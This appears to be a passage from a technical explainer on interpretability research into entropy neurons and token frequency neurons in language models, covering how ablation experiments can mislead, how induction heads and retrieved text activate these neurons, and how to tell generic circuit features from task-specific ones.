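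### The directions that the unembedding matrix ignores

In GPT-2 Small, the unembedding matrix has far more outputs than inputs, so it has room to pass on everything in the residual stream. It is therefore surprising that a long vector could leave almost no trace in the logits. Stolfo and colleagues examined the matrix W with singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits any matrix into three parts:

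W = UΣVᵀ

The columns of V are 768 perpendicular directions in the residual stream. Σ contains a singular value for each direction, which is the factor by which the matrix stretches a vector pointing that way. The columns of U are the patterns of logits that these directions produce. Suppose, for illustration, that one direction has a singular value of 50 and another has 0.01. A vector of length 10 in the first direction becomes a logit vector of length 500. A vector of the same length in the second direction becomes a logit vector of length 0.1, spread over 50,257 logits.

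In GPT-2 Small, the singular values drop sharply to nearly zero around index 755. The dozen or so directions after that point make up the effective null space. A true null space would have singular values of exactly zero.

Before making these measurements, the researchers remove two things that cannot affect the probabilities. From the unembedding matrix, they subtract the average row, which only adds the same amount to every logit. They also remove the part of each neuron's output vector that the normalisation subtracts when it centres the stream.

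The score ρ measures how much of a neuron's output falls in the effective null space. If V₀ contains the k directions with the smallest singular values,

ρ = ‖V₀ᵀw‖ / ‖w‖

For GPT-2 Small, Stolfo and colleagues set k to 12. A neuron that writes only to the null space has a ρ of 1, while a random vector would have a ρ of about √(12/768), or 0.125. All the entropy neurons they examined wrote almost entirely to the null space. Across the final layer, the neurons with the highest ρ also had the highest mediated shares. Since ρ comes from the weights and the mediated share comes from ablation on real text, their agreement is good evidence for the mechanism.

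Choosing k is partly a matter of judgement. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports that the neurons also write somewhat to directions just outside the null space, where the singular values are still approaching zero.

Dropout may help create the null space. It randomly switches off some activations during training, which encourages a model to store information redundantly. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in whether dropout was applied to the residual stream. The version with dropout had generally lower singular values, and the gap was larger for about the ten smallest. The researchers expect entropy neurons to be more common in models trained with dropout, but they do not rule them out in models trained without it. Their evidence comes from one pair of small models.

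### Halving the logits by hand

Suppose a model has three possible next tokens with logits of 4, 2 and 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. The entropy is 0.44 nats. A nat is the unit of entropy when it is calculated with the natural logarithm instead of log₂, and equals about 1.44 bits.

Suppose also that the residual stream has length 10, and that an entropy neuron adds a vector with a squared length of 300 in the effective null space, at right angles to the stream. The stream's new length is √(100 + 300) = 20, twice the original, so all the logits halve, to 2, 1 and 0.

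The probabilities become 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, and entropy rises to 0.83 nats. The same token still ranks first. The effect on the loss depends on which token actually comes next:

| Token that comes next | Loss before | Loss after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked first | 0.143 | 0.408 | +0.265 |
| Ranked second | 2.143 | 1.408 | −0.735 |
| Ranked third | 4.143 | 2.408 | −1.735 |

If the next token is always one of the model's top two, halving the logits lowers the average loss only when the top token is correct less than 73.5% of the time. The model gave that token a probability of 86.7%, so the neuron helps only if the model was overconfident by more than 13 percentage points.

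Stolfo and colleagues saw this pattern in neuron 11.2378 of GPT-2 Small when they reduced its activation to the average, only where it was above average. The neuron slightly raised the loss where the model was right and prevented a much larger loss where the model was confidently wrong. In one passage from C4, the neuron is active after the token "Mes", where the model confidently but wrongly predicts "otherapy". The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B, 31.3228, had the same two effects. Stolfo and colleagues describe neuron 11.2378 as a hedging mechanism. They found a much larger effect on entropy in repeated text, which the next section covers.

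The loss pattern is weaker evidence of calibration than it may seem. As the table shows, anything that shrinks the logits raises the loss on right answers and lowers it on wrong ones, even if it acts at random. To improve calibration, a neuron has to be more active where the model is more overconfident. Stolfo and colleagues measured loss and entropy, not ECE or the Brier score, and they acknowledge that entropy is only a rough proxy for confidence.

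### Which models have entropy neurons

Stolfo and colleagues looked for entropy neurons in five model families: GPT-2, Pythia, Microsoft's Phi-2, Google's Gemma and Meta's LLaMA2. In each model they found final-layer neurons that write mostly to the effective null space, but the share of the effect that passes through the normalisation varied a lot:

| Model | Tokens in the ablation test | Approximate mediated share |
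|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 25,600 | 80% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 12,800 | not given |
| Phi-2 | 12,800 | 80% |
| LLaMA2 7B | 7,680 | 80% |
| Pythia 410M | 25,600 | 30–40% |
| Pythia 1B | not given | 30–40% |
| Gemma 2B | 7,680 | 30–40% |

LLaMA2 uses RMSNorm, which does not subtract the mean, but the mechanism works the same way because RMSNorm, like LayerNorm, divides the residual stream by its size. In a test on 4,000 tokens, ablating LLaMA2's entropy neurons changed the entropy of the prediction but rarely changed which token ranked first.

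In Pythia and Gemma, more than half of the effect does not depend on the denominator. Calling these neurons entropy neurons is reasonable, but they probably do more than shrink all the logits by the same factor. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that differences in architecture and training explain the variation between models, but they did not test this in detail.

*Context Copying Modulation* (2025) later reported significant effects from ablating entropy neurons in models of up to 8 billion parameters. The largest commercial models are far larger, so it is unclear how much they rely on the mechanism.

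### Token frequency neurons

A model can also become less confident by shifting its prediction towards how often each word occurs overall. When the context gives few clues about the next word, "the" is a better guess than "quark". Stolfo and colleagues looked for neurons that move the prediction towards or away from these overall frequencies, and called them token frequency neurons.

They worked mainly with Pythia 410M because its training text, the Pile, is public, which let them count how often each token occurs. They measured the distance between these frequencies and the model's prediction with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Over 10,000 tokens, the divergence tended to be smaller when entropy was higher, meaning that the model's predictions tended to be closer to the token frequencies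 when it was less sure.

To isolate this kind of change, the researchers define a frequency direction v in logit space. Each token's entry in v is the logarithm of its frequency minus the average log frequency across the vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary has only "the", "cat" and "quark", with frequencies of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. Their logarithms are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41, so v is (1, 0, −1). Adding a positive multiple of v to the logits favours common tokens over rare ones, and subtracting it does the opposite.

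Stolfo and colleagues then ablate a neuron and undo only the part of the change that lies along v. If l is the original set of logits and l′ the set after ablation, the corrected logits are

l̃ = l′ + ((l · v − l′ · v) / ‖v‖²) v

Suppose ablation changes the logits from (1, 3, 0) to (2, 3, −0.5). The dot product with v rises from 1 to 2.5, and ‖v‖² is 2, so the correction subtracts 0.75v. The corrected logits are (1.25, 3, 0.25). They differ from the original logits by (0.25, 0, 0.25), which has no component along v.

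The rest of the method is the same as for entropy neurons. The total effect compares the loss under l with the loss under l′, and the direct effect compares the loss under l with the loss under l̃. A neuron whose effect mostly disappears after the correction acts mainly by shifting the balance between common and rare tokens. In this test, "direct" describes any effect that does not go through the frequency direction, which is a little confusing because token frequency neurons do act directly on the logits.

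In Pythia 410M, some final-layer neurons had a large share of their effect along the token frequency direction. Ablating them changed the KL divergence about as much as ablating some of the entropy neurons did. Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B with about 60% of their effect along this direction. GPT-2's training text is not public, so they estimated its token frequencies from 500 million tokens of similar web text. Token frequency neurons may matter less in GPT-2 Small, where ablating them changed the KL divergence considerably less than ablating the entropy neurons did.

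Some neurons in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B had a clearly negative share, meaning that their effect grew when the researchers removed the change along the frequency direction. In these neurons, that change works against the neuron's other effects.

When neuron 23.417 in Pythia 410M is more active, the prediction moves closer to the overall token frequencies and the model becomes less confident. The neuron's output vector points against the frequency direction, so it suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. This is surprising because one would expect a neuron with this effect on the prediction to promote common tokens.

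This is possible because a model can favour common tokens more than their frequencies justify. Suppose its logits for "the", "cat" and "quark" are 4, 2 and 0, so that "the" gets 86.7%, well above its overall frequency of 66.5%. A neuron that subtracts v from the logits changes them to 3, 2 and 1. By suppressing the common token, it brings the probabilities to 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, exactly the overall frequencies, and raises entropy from 0.44 to 0.83 nats. Stolfo and colleagues conclude that Pythia 410M must, on average, overpredict common tokens.

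In this example, the result is the same as when an entropy neuron halves the logits, but the two kinds of neuron behave differently in other contexts. Suppose "quark" is the most likely next word and the logits are 0, 2 and 4. Halving them reduces the probability of "quark" from 86.7% to 66.5%. Subtracting v changes them to −1, 2 and 5, which raises it to 95.0%. A neuron like 23.417 can therefore make a model more confident when the likely word is rare, even if it reduces confidence on average. An entropy neuron that only rescales the logits reduces confidence whichever word is most likely.

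Ablating one neuron at a time may also miss much of how a model handles word frequency. *Distributed Specialization* (2025) reports that language models spread their processing of rare tokens over many neurons and have no separate module for it.

### What ablation can hide

McGrath and colleagues measured how much a model's other layers compensated when they ablated one layer. They used a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 factual prompts. For each layer, they compared its direct effect on the logit of the most likely token with the effect of ablating it. For most prompts and layers, ablation had the smaller effect. They had expected its effect to be at least as large, because ablating a layer also deprives later layers of information.

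This happened because later layers partly compensated for the ablation. After the researchers ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often raised the token's logit more than before, and late MLP layers lowered it less. The effect was strongest in the middle of the network, where these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, which earlier researchers had suspected of teaching models to compensate in this way.

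Stolfo and colleagues ablate neurons only in the last layer, so no later layer can compensate for the change. Compensation would be a problem in a search for similar neurons earlier in the network. Even neuron 22.2882, the opposing neuron in GPT-2 Medium, has one layer after it.

The final normalisation can compensate even for a component in the last layer. Rushing and Nanda, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derived how it affects the ablation of an attention head. If S is the original denominator and S′ the denominator after ablation, then

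change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to a logit of 10, and removing it shortens the residual stream so that S/S′ is 1.02. Rescaling the original logit adds 0.02 × 10 = 0.2, and removing the head's rescaled contribution subtracts 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.51. Although no other component has changed its output, the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, because the 2% change in the denominator offsets more than a third of the head's contribution.

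An ideal entropy neuron has zero direct effect, so the second term of the same formula disappears and only the rescaling of the existing logits remains. In the earlier example, removing the neuron halves the denominator, so S/S′ is 2 and every logit doubles.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that the normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They looked only at the 2% of tokens where each head contributed most, and counted values below 0% as 0% and values above 100% as 100%. They regard the figure as a sign that the effect exists, not as a precise measurement.

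How much the denominator changes depends on what researchers put in place of the original activation. Mean ablation uses the average, zero ablation uses zero, and resample ablation uses the value from a different text. To see the difference for an entropy neuron, take the three-token example again. Without the neuron, the stream has length 10 and the logits are 4, 2 and 0. The neuron's contribution on the current text has a length of 17.3, which halves them. Suppose its average contribution is 7.5, and that two other texts happen to give 10.5 and 24:

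| Replacement | Neuron's contribution | Length of the stream | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original run) | 17.3 | 20 | 66.5% |
| Zero | 0 | 10 | 86.7% |
| Mean | 7.5 | 12.5 | 80.5% |
| Resample, one text | 10.5 | 14.5 | 76.0% |
| Resample, another text | 24 | 26 | 59.6% |

Zero ablation has the largest effect here because it also removes the length the neuron adds on an average text. The model may never have run without that length, so part of the measured change could come from putting it in an unfamiliar state. Mean ablation keeps that length, so it cannot detect a constant contribution, even one the model depends on.

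Resample ablation uses only values that the neuron takes on real text, but a single replacement can make the model either more or less confident. Researchers therefore have to average over several texts, and McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts. Resampling also tends to produce larger changes than mean ablation. If the replacement text is unrelated, the average squared change in the activation is twice as large, because the original and replacement values both vary around the mean.

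Rushing and Nanda compared the three methods on a head in the last layer of Pythia 160M, again using the tokens where the head contributed most. The denominator decreased for 90.66% of these tokens with resample ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head in the same layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the logit of the correct token, even though the head had been promoting that token.

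Some researchers suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation denominator fixed. A fixed denominator gives a cleaner measure of what most components contribute, but it would remove almost all of an entropy neuron's effect. Researchers therefore need to run the ablation both with and without a fixed denominator and compare the two.

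## When entropy neurons switch on: repetition, retrieved text and conflicting facts

Ablation shows that an entropy neuron can make a model less confident, but not what activates the neuron. One clue comes from the passage in which Stolfo and colleagues saw neuron 11.2378 reduce GPT-2 Small's confidence in its incorrect prediction of "otherapy" after "Mes". That prediction would have completed the word "mesotherapy", a cosmetic treatment.

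GPT-2 would be unlikely to predict such a rare ending unless the passage had already mentioned mesotherapy, so the model may have been copying a word from earlier in the text. Most later work on entropy neurons also uses inputs that encourage copying. Models are usually confident when they can copy, so it is hard to tell whether the neurons respond to copying or to confidence.

### Repeated text

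Induction heads help models continue repeated text. Suppose a text contains "Mr. Smith" and, later, another "Mr.". At the second "Mr.", an induction head attends to "Smith", the token that followed the first "Mr.", and raises its logit.

Stolfo and colleagues repeated 100-token passages of web text so that GPT-2 Small could predict the second copy from the first. They describe 100 such inputs in the main text and 500 in an appendix. In the second copy, loss and entropy fell as expected, and the activations of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially. In both GPT-2 Small and LLaMA2 7B, entropy neurons were among the final-layer neurons that changed most.

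The researchers then clipped each neuron's activation during the second copy to its average during the first. Clipping neuron 11.2378 cut entropy by up to 70%, so its extra activity causes much of the uncertainty that remains when text repeats. Clipping neurons 11.584 and 11.2123 slightly raised entropy, so not every entropy neuron makes the model less sure on repeated text.

The 70% is a share of an entropy that is already low, so a fall from 0.5 to 0.15 bits would count. The second copy also matches the first exactly, so a model that copies is nearly always right and the extra uncertainty only makes its predictions worse. Hedging helps in ordinary text, where a repeated phrase can continue differently the second time.

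Clipping neuron 11.2378 lowered entropy by at most 20% on 1,000 web texts that contained the same six-token phrase twice. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports a much smaller effect in GPT-2 Medium, where ablating the top three entropy neurons together lowered entropy by just over 3% and changed the loss by 0.1%.

Neuron 11.2870, by contrast, is strongly active only on the first few tokens of a repeat, where it raises entropy. Higher entropy makes sense there, because a second "Mr." could be followed by a name other than Smith.

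Token frequency neurons can instead lower entropy when text repeats. In Pythia 410M, four of them became more active during repetition, and clipping three of the four raised entropy. One of those three, neuron 23.417, makes the model less confident on average but made it more confident in repeated text.

### From induction heads to entropy neurons

To find out what activates the neurons, Stolfo and colleagues disabled individual induction heads by forcing them to always attend to the first token of a text, as attention heads often do when inactive. Disabling the strongest induction head, head 1 in layer 5, cut the average activation of neuron 11.2378 from about 9 to about 4. Disabling either of the next two induction heads alone made little difference, but disabling all three brought the activation close to its level in the first copy. Disabling other heads in the same two layers had little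 effect, so induction heads cause most of the rise.

An induction head's output contains information about the particular token it is copying, but it might also contain a general signal that the text is repeating. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the strongest head's output with its average over the second copy, which keeps what all repeated text has in common but removes the identity of the token. The neuron's activation fell only from about 9 to about 8, so much of the neuron's response does not depend on which token the head copies.

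However, that general signal is not enough by itself. Putting the same average output into the first copy, where nothing had repeated yet, hardly changed the neuron's activation. The signal also seems to reach the neurons indirectly. For five of the six entropy neurons, the induction heads' direct contribution was not strong and often had the wrong sign. Another head in the last layer and the MLPs in layers 8 to 10 contributed more directly. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that these later components combine the induction signal with the output of heads that detect duplicate tokens, but did not test this.

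### Prompts that contradict stored knowledge

If entropy neurons suppress copying, removing them should make a model more likely to repeat a false statement from its prompt. *Context Copying Modulation* tests this with prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". "Italy" counts as an answer from the context, "France" as one from stored knowledge, and anything else, such as "Spain", as neither.

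The researchers selected final-layer neurons with a low LogitVar and a large share of their output in the effective null space. They did not require a long output vector, because in Llama 3 8B the neurons that met the other two criteria had relatively short ones. In Phi-1.5, 12 of 8,192 neurons met the two criteria. The researchers mean-ablated these neurons and recorded how the answers changed.

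A transition score is the share of answers from one source that switch to another after the ablation. If 3 of 200 answers from stored knowledge switched to the context, that score would be 1.5%. The global transition score is the share of all answers that switch source. For comparison, the researchers also ablated 100 random sets of other neurons, each the same size as the original set.

In Phi-1.5 and Llama 3 8B, the global score was at the 99th percentile of the random sets. It was at the 98th in GPT-2, and lower in Pythia 1.4B (92.5) and Mistral 7B (91). But the changes were small, and few of them were switches from stored knowledge to the context. The averages for the random sets are in brackets:

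| Model | All answers that changed source | From neither to context | From stored knowledge to context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.3% | 3.3% (0.4%) | 0.0% (1.2%) |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.1% | 2.0% (0.7%) | 0.0% (0.3%) |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.0% | 2.5% (0.3%) | 0.4% (0.2%) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.5% | 0.0% (0.3%) | 2.2% (0.6%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.5% | 6.2% (0.2%) | 0.5% (0.9%) |

*Context Copying Modulation* concludes that entropy neurons suppress copying from the context. The third column supports this in four of the five models. The last column covers the direct conflict between "France" and "Italy", where only Mistral 7B shows a clear effect. In three models, ablating entropy neurons moved fewer answers from stored knowledge to the context than ablating random neurons did.

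The replacement value also matters. Using the median instead of the mean lowered the global score in Llama 3 8B to 0.1%, at the 84th percentile of the random sets. With a value up to three standard deviations above the mean, 99.5% of the answers changed source.

The models always chose the most likely token, and a neuron that shrinks all the logits by the same factor cannot change which token that is. If ablating the neurons changes the answer, the change must therefore come from something else they do. Copy suppression heads, which lower the logit of one repeated word, are a more plausible explanation for a switch between "France" and "Italy". The study shows that the selected neurons have some effect on the choice of answer, but provides little evidence about their effect on confidence.

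### Answers from retrieved documents

Many chatbots search a collection of documents and put the results into the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Engineers often use high entropy as a warning that an answer is a hallucination, which here means the documents do not support it. Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) argue in *INTRYGUE* that entropy neurons make this warning less reliable.

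They started with correct answers on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about short passages, and kept those on which the induction heads were most active. Ablating the top five induction heads raised loss and entropy more than ablating five random heads did. Ablating induction heads also lowered the activity of the entropy neurons, measured by the median change, in all three models tested, while ablating random heads had almost no effect. In a separate test, ablating 30 entropy neurons lowered the entropy of the answers, while ablating 50 random neurons from the same layer barely changed it.

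Induction heads therefore raise confidence by supporting the copied answer and lower it by activating entropy neurons. The first effect is stronger, since entropy rises when the heads are removed.

These experiments used chat models, whereas Stolfo and colleagues studied base models. The comparison is still reasonable because *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons in both. A greater concern is that Kuleshova and colleagues chose neurons by LogitVar alone, so some of the 30 may not write to the effective null space.

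Entropy is a misleading measure of confidence if the neurons raise it more on supported answers than on unsupported ones. Suppose the neurons raise the entropy of a supported answer from 0.5 to 0.9 bits, while an unsupported answer, for which the induction heads are inactive, stays at 0.8. The supported answer then looks more doubtful because its entropy is higher. If the neurons raised the entropy of every answer by the same factor, the ranking and the AUROC would not change.

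The proposed correction multiplies entropy by a measure of how idle the induction heads are:

INTRYGUE score = SinkRate × entropy

A head's SinkRate is the highest average attention that any one position in the text receives from the answer's tokens. A high value means the head is attending mostly to one position instead of copying. If the SinkRates in the example are 0.3 for the supported answer and 0.8 for the other, the scores are 0.27 and 0.64, which restores the right order. For long answers, the method uses the lowest SinkRate among the chosen heads and the highest token entropy. For short answers, it averages both.

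Kuleshova and colleagues report relative gains in AUROC of up to 7.8% over the next-best method. On long answers to questions from MS MARCO, a question-answering dataset, the AUROC for detecting hallucinations was:

| Model | Highest entropy alone | Lowest SinkRate alone | INTRYGUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

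The reported margins on these scores are 0.02 to 0.06. SinkRate alone does better than entropy and accounts for most of the gain, particularly in the two Llama models. This makes sense even if entropy neurons play no part, because an answer is more likely to lack support when the model isn't copying from the documents. Kuleshova and colleagues do not report a direct test of the explanation, which would be to ablate the entropy neurons and check whether plain entropy then detects hallucinations better.

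On CoQA, where answers are a few words long, the method scored about the same as average entropy in Mistral 7B (0.82 against 0.83) and higher in Llama 2 7B (0.79 against 0.74). It also raised more false alarms on "yes" and "no" answers, which a model usually works out instead of copying. In Llama 3.1 8B, the false alarm rate on these answers rose from 31% to 43%. Because the method measures support from the documents, a model that copies a false statement from them gets a low score.

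### Copying or confidence

Entropy neurons might respond to a signal that the model is copying, or they might respond whenever the model is about to make a confident prediction. The induction experiments fit both accounts. Disabling induction heads removes the copying signal but also makes the model less confident, so the neurons should become less active under either account.

The test with averaged outputs doesn't settle whether the neuron responds to a copying signal or to the model's confidence, either. The neuron stayed active when the strongest head no longer pointed to a particular token, which suggests a copying signal. But the other induction heads could still copy, so the model may have remained confident. The averaged output had little effect in the first copy, as expected if the neuron responds to confidence, since the model had nothing to be confident about there.

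Neuron 11.2870 fits neither account in its simple form, because its activity drops while the model keeps copying with growing confidence. Evidence from ordinary text also counts against a single trigger. Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, recorded the last MLP of GPT-2 Small on 512,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. Neuron 11.2123, one of the six entropy neurons, was strongly active on 11.3% of tokens, often on fragments of words, where the model is still very uncertain about what comes next. This does not look like a response to high confidence, but it is only weak evidence against the copying account, because Balogh did not separate repeated fragments from new ones.

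A proper control would vary copying and confidence separately. Researchers would have to measure confidence with the neuron ablated, since its own activity changes the entropy. They should also measure the induction heads directly instead of assuming that repeated text activates them: *Repetition Neurons* (2024) found that neurons linked to repetition lined up with induction heads in Gemma 2B, but not clearly in two other models. Three kinds of input would be enough:

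| Input | Neuron's activity if it responds to copying | If it responds to confidence |
|---|---|---|
| An exact repeat of a long passage | High | High |
| "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", with no earlier mention of Paris | Low | High |
| "Mr." after both "Mr. Smith" and "Mr. Jones" | High | Low |

If entropy neurons respond to confidence of any kind, they also raise entropy when a model correctly recalls a fact from memory. The induction heads would be inactive in that case, so the correction in *INTRYGUE* would barely change the inflated entropy.

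## Generic features that recur across circuits

A feature that regulates confidence should be useful in almost any text, so it should appear in the circuits of many unrelated prompts. Many features that have little to do with confidence also recur across circuits. Some mark that a text is in French or contains numbers, and others track how far a sentence has progressed. These generic features do not explain what is particular to any one circuit, and researchers need a way to distinguish confidence features from them.

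### Necessary features that do not explain the answer

Lindsey and colleagues call a large part of a typical attribution graph "boring" because the features in that part fill a basic and obvious role. In their example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "calc: 36+59=" using two paths. On one path, features for the rough size of the two numbers activate a feature for sums near 92. On the other, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together the paths produce 95.

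Many other features in such graphs only mark that the prompt is about mathematics, or raise the logits of numbers in general. Without them, the model might not answer with a number at all, but they would be just as active if the right answer were a different number, such as 94.

Generic features can be mistaken for confidence features because ablating one can make the model much less sure of its answer. In an invented example, only three continuations matter, with logits of 7 for "95", 4 for "94" and 5 for a line break. One feature adds 3 to the logit of every number, and another adds 3 to "95" alone.

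| Feature removed | "95" | "94" | Line break | Odds of "95" against "94" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 4.2% | 11.4% | 20 to 1 |
| The one that raises every number | 26.5% | 1.3% | 72.1% | 20 to 1 |
| The one that raises only "95" | 21.2% | 21.2% | 57.6% | 1 to 1 |

The odds between the two numbers show that the first feature controls whether the model gives a number, while the second controls which number it gives. A researcher who recorded only the probability of "95" would see a large drop for each feature and might conclude that both regulate confidence.

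### Firing rates, recurrence and contrasts

The easiest way to find generic features is to count how often each one is active. Researchers usually call a feature dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. The count requires no attribution graph, but it depends on the text. A feature for numbers is rarely active in a novel but active on every addition prompt, so researchers should measure this on both ordinary text and the prompts they study.

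Researchers can also count how many circuits a feature appears in. This takes more work, and the result depends on whether they count every active feature or only the influential ones. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and picked out 27 features that seemed to work across languages. Of these, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three graphs after pruning. Both counts may be too low, because a transcoder can split one property over several features, and two prompts may then use different features for the same step.

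Recurrence alone does not make a feature generic. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 takes part in many circuits, but it helps determine the answer in each of them. Besides arithmetic, it is active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic references. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps the model predict the year 1995, apparently by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for numbers that both end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

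Comparing two matched prompts can separate generic features from those specific to one prompt. For example, features for mathematics and for numbers in general should be about equally strong in "36+59" and "36+58", so they cancel when a researcher subtracts one prompt's graph from the other's. The feature for sums ending in 5 should remain, because it is active only for "36+59".

The choice of contrast determines which features cancel. If the second prompt is "16+59", the last digits are the same and the sums are 95 and 75. The feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 cancels, while the features for rough size remain. A feature is therefore generic only relative to a comparison, and researchers need to choose a comparison that varies what they want to explain. Comparing two sums that the model answers with equal confidence would cancel the confidence features along with the generic ones.

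### How much overlap to expect

To decide whether two circuits share more features than they would by accident, researchers need a baseline. Suppose there are N features and each circuit contains k of them, picked at random. Each feature in the second circuit has a chance of k/N of being in the first as well, so the expected number of shared features is

k × k/N = k²/N

Two circuits that each contain 200 out of 10,000 features would share an average of 200 × 200 / 10,000 = 4 features by chance. If the circuits for an addition prompt and a subtraction prompt share 60 features, the overlap is 15 times what chance predicts.

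This baseline is easy to beat because it assumes that every feature is equally likely to appear. Suppose that 50 of the 10,000 features appear in every circuit. Any two circuits would share those 50, plus about 150²/9,950 = 2.3 of the rest by chance. An addition prompt and a line of poetry would therefore share about 52 features, 13 times the chance level, even though only one involves arithmetic. So only about 8 of the 60 features that addition and subtraction share would be evidence that the two tasks have something in common.

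In the 30-million-feature transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, two random sets of 235 features, about the number active on an average token, would share 0.002 features on average. A single shared feature would therefore be 500 times the chance level. Overlap with an unrelated task is a stronger control than chance because it includes all the features the model uses to read and write any text.

Lindsey and colleagues used this kind of control to test whether features work across languages. They recorded which features were active anywhere in a paragraph and in its translation, then divided the number active in both by the number active in either, a ratio called the Jaccard similarity. For comparison, they calculated the same ratio for unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. They found that features in the middle layers work across languages much more than features in the first and last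 layers do.

An unrelated control task should have the same format as the task under study. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) compares two tasks that both require a yes or no answer, and notes that shared components could either weigh evidence or produce the answer. A control task with yes or no answers but different content would help show which.

### Components that several circuits share

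Early studies of reuse looked at attention heads in small models. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo et al., 2023) compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium: completing sentences such as one in which John gives Mary a drink, and naming the colour of one object in a list of coloured objects. The circuits for the two tasks shared about 78% of their attention heads. Random circuits would each need about 300 of the model's 384 heads to overlap that much, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, the figure alone does not show how many of these heads would also appear in the circuit for an unrelated task.

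Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, compared how GPT-2 Small continues sequences of numerals, number words and months. To ablate a component, they replaced its activation with its average on corrupted prompts, in which "1 2 3" might become "8 1 4", rather than with zero. The corrupted prompts still contain numbers, so this replacement should hardly change a component that only marks the presence of numbers.

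Four heads were important in all three circuits. The table shows how much performance fell when the researchers removed each one. They measured performance as the logit of the correct next item minus the logit of the last item in the prompt.

| Head | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, head 1 | 44% | 79% | 52% |
| Layer 4, head 4 | 33% | 34% | 73% |
| Layer 7, head 11 | 42% | 45% | 45% |
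| Layer 9, head 1 | 35% | 28% | 43% |

Lan and colleagues propose that the head in layer 4 detects neighbouring members of a sequence, the head in layer 7 brings this information to the last token, and the head in layer 9 helps produce the next member. They propose no role for the head in layer 0, although removing it caused the largest loss on two of the three tasks. It may be a generic head that the model needs for reading most texts. Testing it on a task without sequences would help settle this.

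Newer work suggests that many circuits would fail such a test. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five models. When the circuits consisted of attention heads and whole MLPs, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy about as much as ablating another task's circuit. Circuits made of individual MLP neurons were more specific to their task but varied much more between examples of the same task. A drop in performance after ablation is therefore weak evidence that a set of heads and MLPs is specific to one task. The same control matters for any claim that a shared circuit produces overconfidence across several tasks.

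Circuits can also share many connections and still do different things. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this by running a circuit found on one task on the examples of another. They kept the 5% of edges that contributed most, ablated the rest, and calculated

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

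Here m is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a specific wrong one, and "empty" is the model with every edge ablated. A circuit that works as well as the full model scores 1, and one that works no better than the empty model scores 0.

In Llama-3.1-8B, an arithmetic circuit scored 0.92 on arithmetic. On entity binding, where the model must remember which object is in which box, it scored −0.17. The entity-binding circuit scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on arithmetic. Rai and colleagues then mixed the two sets of examples and searched for a single circuit. It scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on entity binding, so it looked like one mechanism behind both tasks. Its edges suggest otherwise:

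| Where else the edge appears | Share of the mixed circuit |
|---|---|
| In both separate circuits | 28% |
| Only in the arithmetic circuit | 15% |
| Only in the entity-binding circuit | 55% |
| In neither | 2% |

More than a quarter of the edges appear in both circuits, but these shared edges are not enough to make either circuit work on the other task. This is consistent with the shared edges being generic parts that contribute to both tasks but do nothing specific to either.

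Rai and colleagues found a similar problem within single tasks. They wrote variants of each task, for example with two or three people in the sentence, and tested 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86 only one circuit did, and in 7 neither did. The median Jaccard similarity between the two circuits was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that did not transfer.

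Two circuits of equal size with a Jaccard similarity of 0.45 share 62% of their edges. Two random selections of 5% of the edges would share only 5% of theirs. Even the pairs that fail to transfer in either direction therefore overlap about 12 times more than chance predicts, and overlap hardly distinguishes pairs that transfer fully from pairs that transfer one way. To show that two behaviours depend on the same confidence mechanism, researchers should count shared edges and also test whether the circuit transfers.

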